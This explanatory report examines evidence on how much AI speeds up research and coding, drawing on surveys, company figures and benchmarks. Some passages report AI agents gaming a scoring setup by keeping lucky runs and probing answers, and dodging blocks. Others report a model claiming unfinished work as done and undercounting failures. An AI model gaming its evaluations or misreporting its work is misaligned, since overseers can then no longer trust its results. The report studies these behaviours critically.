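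Checking AI output takes up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of people who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters. If respondents did not subtract this time before answering, their answers overstate the saving.

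About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Saving seven hours on reading and analysis does not produce seven hours' worth of extra findings if the laboratory is already full. AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers, but they may also have to wait for chips.

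Hall notes that the study recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Many of the researchers also work for Google, which sells AI tools.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), OpenAI asked 250 people to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI and to say how long it would take with AI. The result is a forecast by people who had chosen to use the product, and is not evidence that discovery has already sped up.

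### What the large developer surveys found

The biggest surveys cover programmers in general. More than 30,000 people answered the *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. About 80% said they used AI for at least an hour a day, and 62% viewed it favourably. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) adds that people who develop with AI mostly use it to write code in areas they know well (67%) and to debug (61%). METR's first trial found that AI slowed experienced developers most on familiar work, so frequent use doesn't prove that AI saves time.

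In the 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on software development, more than 80% of respondents said AI had increased their productivity and 59% said it had improved their code, according to Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025). These figures show how many respondents see a benefit, but not how large it is.

*Evolving with AI* (2026) compares survey answers with activity logs. In its survey, 82.3% of developers said AI had raised their productivity, and 56.5% said they now spent less time coding. In the logs, the number of characters that AI users typed grew by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. AI users were writing more code, as the repository studies also found, but character counts don't show whether they saved time or produced anything more valuable.

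### Different questions, different answers

Stack Overflow changed the answer options for its survey question about trust in AI between 2025 and 2026, so the results are not a reliable measure of any change in opinion. It reports that 87% of developers had some trust in AI output in 2026, up from 31% a year earlier. The 2025 options ranged from high trust to high distrust. In 2026, the most popular answer, chosen by 48%, was that they trusted AI when they could easily verify its output. A developer who distrusts AI and checks everything could honestly choose that answer, and Stack Overflow would count it as trust.

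Two surveys found opposite trends in developers' trust in AI between 2024 and 2025. The share of developers who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% to 46%, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025). TechTarget (2025) reported that the share of DORA respondents with little or no trust in AI fell from 39.2% to 30%. The surveys reached different people, and DORA let its respondents say that they trusted AI "somewhat".

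Questions about time saved can also leave out important downsides. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) asked technical workers how many hours their own coding agent had saved or lost them in the past week. The question didn't cover time spent on material that colleagues had made with AI, or mental effort, which 31% said had increased and 51% said had fallen. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% named experiments and learning that had not yet brought any tangible benefit. Hours saved on such work may or may not lead to a benefit later.

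However a survey question is worded, respondents have to imagine doing the same work without AI. This probably gets harder as they forget what working without it was like. A developer who has used agents for a year may start comparing this month with last month instead.

That may help explain an odd result from the software company Atlassian. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year. Yet METR's respondents thought their gains had grown, and company records showed output rising. The drop could also come from a change in Atlassian's sample or wording, or from developers becoming more aware of the time they spend correcting AI. This figure alone doesn't show that the tools had become less useful.

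### Who answers

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took its survey, though a much higher share of its staff and their contacts did. METR suspects that people who finish a long survey about AI have thought about it a lot or hold unusual views. If a fifth of programmers were enthusiasts, and 4% of them responded compared with 1% of everyone else, enthusiasts would supply half the answers. Paying people may attract some who don't care about AI, but it cannot fully correct for a response rate this low.

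Some surveys also ask certain questions only of people who use AI. A 2025 survey of scientists who program, described in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), asked current users for a specific, recent example of their use. People who had never tried AI, or had stopped using it, got different questions. This suits a study of how people use the tools, but an average gain calculated only from current users would leave out many of the people AI helped least.

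Surveys generally show larger gains than experiments do, but it is hard to tell how much they exaggerate. METR notes that most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were better. The only study METR knows of that measured both beliefs and results in the same people is its own trial of 16 developers.

### Asking about value, and asking managers

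METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed when they track how much AI speeds up their research. However, the mismatched answers to METR's own questions suggest that people find value hard to estimate. Even an accurate answer would describe only one person's contribution, so it wouldn't show how much faster the company's models improve.

METR also recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity. They help decide whether AI tools are worth the money and can compare the work of several people, so they may have a better idea of what a team would have delivered without AI.

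This seems sensible, but METR has not yet shown that managers are more accurate. A manager who has promised the company a large gain from AI has a reason to see one. Economists and machine learning experts who were not doing the work also predicted the result of METR's first trial, and their forecasts were even less accurate than the developers' own. Companies could test the idea by asking managers and their staff the same question and comparing both answers with records of finished projects.

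### Change over time

Surveys are better at tracking change than at measuring the size of the effect, provided the wording and the mix of respondents stay the same. Suppose people always overestimate their uplift by a third. If the true figure rises from 0.9x to 1.5x, they will report 1.2x and then 2x. Both answers are too high, and the first makes a slowdown look like a speedup, but the increase of two-thirds is correct. If the size of people's errors changes as they get used to AI, the reported increase will be wrong too.

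Questions about use are less prone to error because people don't have to imagine anything. The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). DORA's figures were higher, at 76% in 2024 and 90% in 2025. Among researchers worldwide, use rose from 37% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Charting a Course for AI in Science*. Use grew quickly in all three sets of figures, though the levels differed.

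METR wants to survey the same people again, which would keep changes in the sample from being mistaken for changes in the effect of AI. METR could also compare the 2.5x that respondents predicted for March 2027 with what they report then.

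## What AI companies report about their own staff and code

AI companies have evidence that outside researchers mostly lack, including private code, logs of agent sessions and staff who use new models before the public can. They say AI writes 75% to 90% of their code, and Anthropic says its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to. These figures don't measure how much faster the companies' models improve, and each company sells the AI it describes.

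### How much of the code AI writes

Companies differ in how they count their AI-written code share, the fraction of new code they attribute to AI. Anthropic explains its method most fully. According to its *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code launched in February 2025.

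Anthropic's executives have publicly said that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. Both this figure and the 80% could be right, because the executives included scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only lines merged into production. Anthropic considers the 80% conservative. Its tracking system misses some of Claude's work, and other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines, so people typed less than a fifth of the total.

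OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in spring 2026 that AI was writing about 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) points out that this could mean AI wrote 80% of the lines OpenAI kept, or that it played some part in 80% of the coding work, even if a person then rewrote the result. Brockman added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, which fits the second meaning better.

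Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Meta was aiming for a similar level by mid-2026.

| Source | Share | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's records | More than 80% | May 2026 | Lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
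| Anthropic's executives | 90% or more | From 2025 | All code, including scripts and experiments |
| OpenAI's president | About 80% | Spring 2026 | Unclear |
| Google's chief executive | 75% | April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |

The amount of code described as "generated by AI" depends on whether one counts all the text a programmer accepts or only the text that survives editing. If a programmer accepts 100 lines from an AI and then rewrites 40 of them, the total is 100 lines by the first measure and 60 by the second.

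AI probably generates a much larger share of the code at these companies than elsewhere. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

### Why a 90% share is not a tenfold speedup

AI can write 90% of an engineer's code without making the engineer anywhere near ten times as fast, because writing code is only part of the job and the AI's work has to be directed and checked. Suppose an engineer with a 40-hour week spends 16 hours writing code and 24 on design, reviews and meetings. If AI writes 90% of the lines, typing the rest takes 1.6 hours. If instructing the AI and checking its work takes another 6, the same work now takes 31.6 hours, a speedup of 1.27x. Even if the AI needed no instructions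 or checking, the speedup would be only 1.56x.

The share of code written by AI doesn't even show whether the amount of code has changed. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might let AI write 90 of them. Another might keep writing 100 by hand while agents add 900 more. AI's share is 90% in both cases, but the second engineer produces ten times as much code, which may or may not be useful.

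### Eight times as much code

Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Elsewhere in the same article, the company says current output is eight times that of the whole period from 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose in 2025, so the two statements can't both be exact. For example, if engineers merged twice as much in 2025 as in each earlier year, eight times the five-year average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

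Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company says it does not reward people for writing more lines, which removes one reason to pad the code. But large increases in code can produce much smaller increases in finished software. In the study of GitHub developers by Demirer and colleagues, interactive agents raised lines changed by a similar factor but releases by only 20%.

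The eightfold figure also suggests that Claude's true share of merged code is above 80%. If Claude wrote exactly 80%, the other 20% would be, per engineer, 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024. Engineers probably don't write more code by hand now than they did then, and one employee said in spring 2026 that they had written no code themselves for about five months. Much of that 20% is probably automatic output or Claude's unlabelled work.

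Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They may be very useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would not have assigned anyone to make them.

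Anthropic's staff do not fully agree on the quality of Claude's code, but many believe it was worse than their colleagues' code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Claude now also reviews proposed changes before engineers merge them. Anthropic tested this on past changes and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Even so, human review has become a bottleneck, as it did at the software company that He and colleagues studied.

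### What Anthropic's staff said in August 2025

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them. In its most detailed study, from August 2025, the company surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It used an automated tool to analyse 200,000 Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

Anthropic (2025) reported in December that its staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive with it, on average. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work and been 20% more productive. One in seven thought Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

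For most types of task, people said they spent slightly less time and produced considerably more. But some spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to debug or understand its code. Others chose to test their work more thoroughly or explore unfamiliar code. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work.

Staff estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work, including data dashboards, documentation and extra experiments, would not otherwise have happened. If Claude helped with 59% of all their work, about 16% of the total was additional work of this kind. For someone whose output rose from 100 units to 150, 24 units would be additional work and 126 would be the kind they did before, so their ordinary output would have risen by only 26%. This calculation is rough because it assumes that staff based their estimates of these shares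 on output, not hours.

Anthropic's records also show that pull requests merged per engineer per day rose by 67% when its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code. Anthropic says this roughly agrees with the survey, but it is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, comparing developers with their colleagues more than halved the apparent gain.

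The transcripts suggest that staff gave Claude more independence over time. Between February and August, the average session's longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21, and the number of messages from people fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The share of tasks that involved new features rose from 14% to 37%. These percentages are shares of a sample, so they do not measure how much total work increased.

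Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* probably attracted keen AI users. Anthropic got 68 responses by posting in internal chat channels and 64 by messaging 207 people directly. The answers were not anonymous, as the first question asked for the respondent's name. Respondents had to remember how much they had used AI a year earlier and choose from ranges as wide as 20 to 40%, so the apparent doubling in use is only approximate.

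### From 2x to 4x

Anthropic also surveys smaller groups of staff for its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. In the November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, heavy users of Claude reported a median gain of 2x and a mean gain of more than 3x. A few very large estimates raised the mean. Heavy users are likely to gain more than average, so the company as a whole may not have moved beyond the 1.5x reported in August.

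In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that staff could use before its release. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with it as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded many tasks they took on only because AI made them easy.

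The answer is still higher than the median of 3x for speed in a survey of technical workers that METR ran around the same time, and at least twice that survey's medians for value. Anthropic's staff may have gained more because they had a better model and more experience with it. They may also have overrated their own company's product.

Anthropic expects the true gain in March was "somewhat lower" than 4x but gives no corrected figure. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and cites METR's evidence that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. Respondents were also estimating their personal output, so a true 4x would still not mean that Anthropic's models improved four times as fast.

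### The survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of the company's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer settle the question, so Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on the survey answers of 16 employees.

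In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

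The wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees read at the start of the survey that it would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five people initially gave a higher answer than "less than 50%". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people who gave the lowest answer. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR criticised Anthropic for counting the missing answer as a no and expected the company to correct it. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it received only summaries of the conversations.

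METR considered the small sample a minor problem. It was more concerned about the coarse answer options and about whether employees could judge the model accurately. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option such as "less than 1%".

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this partly on its own tests and partly on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. But it objected that AI could speed up research enormously without fully replacing a researcher. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could be much faster even though the answer to Anthropic's question would still be no.

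Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review. It allowed publication and redacted nothing.

### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about how much its staff use AI than about how much they gain from it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from the company's Codex agent. By June 2026, Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes) that OpenAI's employees generated across Codex and ChatGPT. Codex's share was 63% among business customers and 17% among individual users.

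Employees often ran several agents at once. In one week in June, 29% of those using Codex had at least five running together at some point, and only 11% never ran more than one at a time. On June 11, the median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours. For each of the heaviest 1% of users, several agents running in parallel worked a total of at least about 71 hours a day.

Among OpenAI's staff, researchers increased their use of AI most. Their median output of tokens was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, compared with 27 times for engineers, according to Johnston and colleagues in OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). The paper attributes part of the growth to the switch from chat to agents. An agent writes many intermediate steps to finish a job for which a chat assistant may write one answer, so the increase does not mean that researchers did anything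 like 56 times as much research.

A later report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), covers only the company's research organisation. By mid-August, AI agents there ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had run for less time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

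An agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as one agent-workday, just like an agent that solves a hard problem, so the figure is not equivalent to three extra colleagues for every researcher. The $600 is not a measure of what the work was worth either, because OpenAI sets no limits on how much AI its employees use.

Some of OpenAI's other measures are closer to research output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI had also acquired much more computing power. Researchers asked fewer questions in one of the main technical support channels. One team stopped holding help sessions because few people came. Its members could then spend the time improving other systems, a benefit that counts of code wouldn't capture.

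Agents' success rate on tasks from researchers also rose between January and July. Over six months, however, people still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and left out sessions with unclear results. If many of those sessions were failures, the true success rate is lower.

Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a version of Claude also judged which sessions succeeded.

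OpenAI says its systems now match a "research intern", meaning that under human direction they can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It does not estimate the overall speedup, and it expects research progress to grow more slowly than these measures. Epoch AI's analysis of the company's public Codex code also suggests a smaller change than the token counts do.

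Google has released less detail about its own researchers. Pichai said that agents and engineers had completed one complex code migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Google chose this single example, and migrations, like rewrites of whole programs, suit AI unusually well.

### Incentives and access

OpenAI and Anthropic have financial reasons to report large gains, because evidence that AI greatly increases programmers' output can help sell their products and shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in 2026 and was aiming for a stock market listing at a value of up to $1 trillion, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) reported on June 1, days before Anthropic published the eightfold figure, that the company had filed confidentially for its own listing.

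However, high numbers do not always suit the companies. In the February risk report, Anthropic's case for safety depended on staff saying that the model was not very capable. Reports of rapid acceleration may also lead to regulation. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company published the June figures because it wanted to give people a sense of what was coming and to inform lawmakers early.

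Pressure on employees can raise AI use without raising productivity. Google has tied the use of AI tools to performance reviews in some cases, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. An engineer in that position might use AI even for a task that is quicker to do by hand. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* describes staff mocking the company's coding AI and complaining that it makes their work harder. The 75% share of new code doesn't mean that employees find the tools helpful, though the memes don't show how common these complaints are.

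The Next Web criticised Johnston and colleagues' paper about OpenAI for not addressing whether the company encourages employees to use Codex, and noted that no independent party had verified the figures. The first criticism is only partly fair, because the paper describes training sessions and a wider internal effort to spread Codex, though not whether managers require or reward its use.

Unlike most workers, the companies' staff get early access to models, can use large amounts of AI and work beside the people who build it. Johnston and colleagues warn that OpenAI is not a typical workplace. This is a serious problem for estimating AI's effect on the wider economy, but less so for estimating its effect on AI research, since these employees do much of that research. The bigger weakness is that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a randomised comparison of staff working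 with and without AI.

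## Which research tasks AI speeds up, and for whom

The companies' overall figures combine work that AI does almost alone with work that it barely affects. AI helps most with tasks that have a clear goal and a quick way to check the result, such as fixing a program that crashes, and least with deciding which problem is worth studying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic likewise reported that the gains among its own staff were concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement.

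Any ranking of tasks is approximate because the tests use different scales. Some measure how often an AI succeeds and others measure how good its result is, but few measure how much time a researcher saves. Much of the evidence also comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and Claude graded the results in some of those tests.

### Writing and debugging code

AI does a larger share of the coding than of any other part of AI research and development, and by May 2026 Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. Models have also improved on SWE-bench, a public test in which they must fix a reported bug in a real project and pass the project's own tests. According to Anthropic, scores rose from the low single digits to near the maximum in two years.

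AI can save a lot of time when debugging requires a long, tedious search. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging option responsible, then confirmed a fix. This took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days, a speedup of 8x to 12x if a working day is eight hours. Anthropic chose this example to illustrate what Claude can do, so it is probably not typical.

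AI is less reliable at diagnosing the full range of faults a company's engineers deal with. Anthropic tests this with CoBench, which gives a model the company's code, logs, messages and documents as they stood on a past date. The model has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved, and another model compares its answer with the real cause. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from September 2026, scored below that and slightly below the earlier Claude Opus 5, though Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

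People also have to check an agent's reports, including the correct ones, because they can't tell in advance which are wrong. Anthropic searched 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 of them (4.6%), the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as finished or tested when it was not. One engineer asked the model to monitor a software release, and it reported no errors because it had searched for only one type. When people noticed the problem, the model's first count of the failures was too low by a factor of 20.

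### Making a fixed program faster

AI most clearly outperforms people at improving a program's score on a fixed measure. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on code for training a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program 4 times faster.

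These figures are less exact than they look. In June 2026, Anthropic found that earlier runs had used different types of processor, which affected the times. It repeated the test on one type, with about 30 attempts per model:

| Model | Speedup first published in a system card | Speedup when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0x | 4.0x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5x | 16.5x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1x | 30.8x |
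| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.4x | 60.8x |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not published | 69.6x |

The widely quoted 52x matches neither figure for Mythos Preview. The overall trend is similar either way, with about a fifteenfold improvement from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview in the repeated test. However, newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 32.6x, compared with 50.7x for Opus 4.7, because it usually stopped after one round of further improvements.

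The 52-fold speedup refers to the program's running speed, and researchers' productivity does not rise by the same factor. Anthropic also warns against reading the result as a speedup of real training, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already optimised a company's main training code, so it has less room for improvement.

Anthropic's other research-engineering tests also compare models with the estimated results of human effort:

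| Task | Mythos 5's result | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip | 431x | 300x, about 40 hours of work |
| Forecast a series of numbers (lower error is better) | 4.51 | 5.3, about 40 hours |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot (higher score is better) | 29.5 | 12, about 4 hours |
| Build a compiler, which translates code for a computer to run | 85.3% of complex tests passed | 90%, about 40 hours |

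Mythos 5 beat every benchmark except the one for the compiler. But the table doesn't show how much better people would do with more time, or how much time the model would save a researcher who had to define the task and check the result. Anthropic no longer relies on these tests to show that its models are below its safety thresholds, and it did not run them for Mythos 5.1.

### Running experiments and reproducing papers

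To run an experiment that someone else has specified, an agent has to write code, find the right data and tools, start the runs, deal with failures and report the results. Anthropic says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at this. One employee said that models can implement, test and evaluate people's ideas about ten times faster than before.

Anthropic had a model score staff sessions with Mythos 5 by the value of the work, then picked examples near the middle of the range. In one, an interpretability researcher, who studies how models work internally, wanted to steer a model's behaviour in a new way. Claude read the existing code, built the tools, ran the experiment and reported graded results. In another, Claude ran an existing test of fiction writing on four versions of a model. It had to fix login and software problems along the way, and once accidentally shut down its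 own command line.

Reproducing a paper is a similar task with a known answer. In the CORE-Bench test, a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to rerun the analysis and check that the results match. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later. This is good evidence that AI can do much of the routine work of checking other people's research, but weaker evidence about papers published without code, where the method has to be rebuilt from a written description. The benchmark doesn't compare how long the work takes with and without AI, and METR's timed pilot with a fine-tuning script compared only two Claude models.

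### Open problems with a score

Agents can also devise their own experiments if someone gives them a problem and a way to score solutions. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes giving agents an open problem in AI safety: how people can train AI systems more capable than themselves, which they may one day have to do. To imitate this, the researchers had a small model label training examples, with some mistakes, and asked the agents how a larger model could learn from those labels without copying the mistakes.

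They measured success by the share of a performance gap that a method recovered:

share recovered = (new method − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak teacher)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time if it learned from correct answers. A method that recovers 23% of that gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and one that recovers 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

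Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and recovered 97%. They proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results and shared what they found. The project cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. They worked 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for seven days would have worked 112. The people were adjusting known methods rather than searching freely for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them fit their methods to the test data.

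Some agents cheated by trying many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, or by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score to work out the correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and after they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

The researchers therefore tested two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. The best method worked on both mathematics and coding, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also used Anthropic's production training system to try a method on Claude Sonnet 4 that had earlier recovered 78% of the original gap. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, but the result still shows that success with small models may not carry over to the models a company sells.

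A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had more encouraging results. Agents designed training to reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour, including deception. Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behaviour.

For deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for proposals from six experienced safety researchers. But the best human proposal did much better than the human average, and Claude's best method beat it by only 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic does not regard this as a direct comparison. The result is better evidence for the value of repeated testing than for the quality of Claude's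 first ideas.

This time, the methods also worked at a larger scale. Claude Sonnet 5 had 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, that had not yet gone through most of its usual safety training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% for the version that Anthropic released. But people had chosen the benchmarks, which covered only some of the behaviour that matters in a released model.

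### Choosing the next step

Researchers spend much of their day on small decisions, such as whether to rerun an experiment or look for a bug. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make these decisions, using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these points and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

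Anthropic compared its models' suggestions with its researchers' choices at moments it had deliberately picked because the researchers had gone wrong. Claude Opus 4.5, its best model in November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Given this selection, the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. In another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

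Together, the two results allow a rough estimate of when it would pay to follow the model. If people go wrong in a share *f* of their decisions, the model's choice is better in this share of cases:

0.64*f* + 0.20(1 − *f*)

This reaches 50% only when *f* is about 0.68, so by this estimate a researcher would have to be going wrong in about two-thirds of decisions before the model made the better choice most of the time. A researcher who could tell when an investigation was going badly might still gain from asking the model for a second opinion then.

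Both results could be biased because the judge had information about how the person's choice turned out, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion. This probably helped the models when the person had chosen badly and hurt them when the person had chosen well. The improvement from 51% to 64% is more informative because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that models were getting better at spotting some of the mistakes researchers make.

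### Choosing the question

Evidence that AI helps is weakest for choosing what to study and how to recognise success. In the projects with research agents, people chose the problem and the scoring method. In the project by Wen and colleagues, they also gave each of the nine agents a different broad direction to explore. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and reached a lower final score. Anthropic reports that in the later project, 98% of the methods agents proposed for reducing sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users, relied on one published technique.

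METR found a similar weakness in its tests of Mythos 5.1, whose results Anthropic published in the model's system card. The model did extremely well on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, though METR thinks the model's training may have prepared it for tasks like this. It performed below expert level on an open-ended research project and on a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments. METR tentatively thinks that much real AI research is more like these last two tasks, because feedback is scarcer and takes more resources to get than in most tests.

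Researchers disagree about how much this weakness limits progress. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Wen and colleagues suggest that trying a variety of ideas may matter more than good taste, since an idea that sounds elegant can work less well than a simple one.

This is most convincing when experiments are quick. In their project, each training run took less than two hours, so agents could try many ideas that failed. A company can't test hundreds of ideas in its largest training runs, so someone has to choose the few to test. Anthropic also reports that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue, which makes good choices more valuable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, the model was still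 far from being able to replace the company's research scientists and engineers.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Most of these tests measure what AI can do without measuring how much time it saves people in their ordinary work. Researchers try to estimate that saving by analyzing transcripts. An AI model estimates how long the same work would have taken without AI, and the researchers compare that estimate with the time people spent.

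METR applied this method to seven of its staff, which gave the range of 1.5x to 13x. For this analysis, METR told the model to ignore failed or abandoned work, time spent setting up agents, and trivial bugs that the agent introduced and then fixed.

METR checked the model's time estimates against 34 human estimates. For 26 sessions, the estimate came from the person who had done the work. The correlation was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, so the model was fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, but its estimates were usually longer than the human ones. It tended to count work as successful if someone left a session without complaining. It also processed each session separately, so it could miss cases where one session undid or retried the work of another.

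METR also asked several staff how many times faster Claude Code had made them on particular days. Every answer was lower than the estimate from that person's transcripts. Since people often overestimate how much AI helps them, this is another reason to treat the range as a soft upper bound.

The person with the highest figure ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running agents in parallel may explain some of the gain, though it also makes it easier to take on low-value work. The figures cover only time spent with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who gets a 4x speedup during four hours of coding and none during four hours of meetings. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so the overall speedup is 2.5x.

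Anthropic's larger study, the source of the 80% time saving behind Tamkin and McCrory's estimate for the whole economy, covered 100,000 conversations with the Claude chat assistant. Claude estimated how long each task took with its help and how long a professional would have needed without it. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI.

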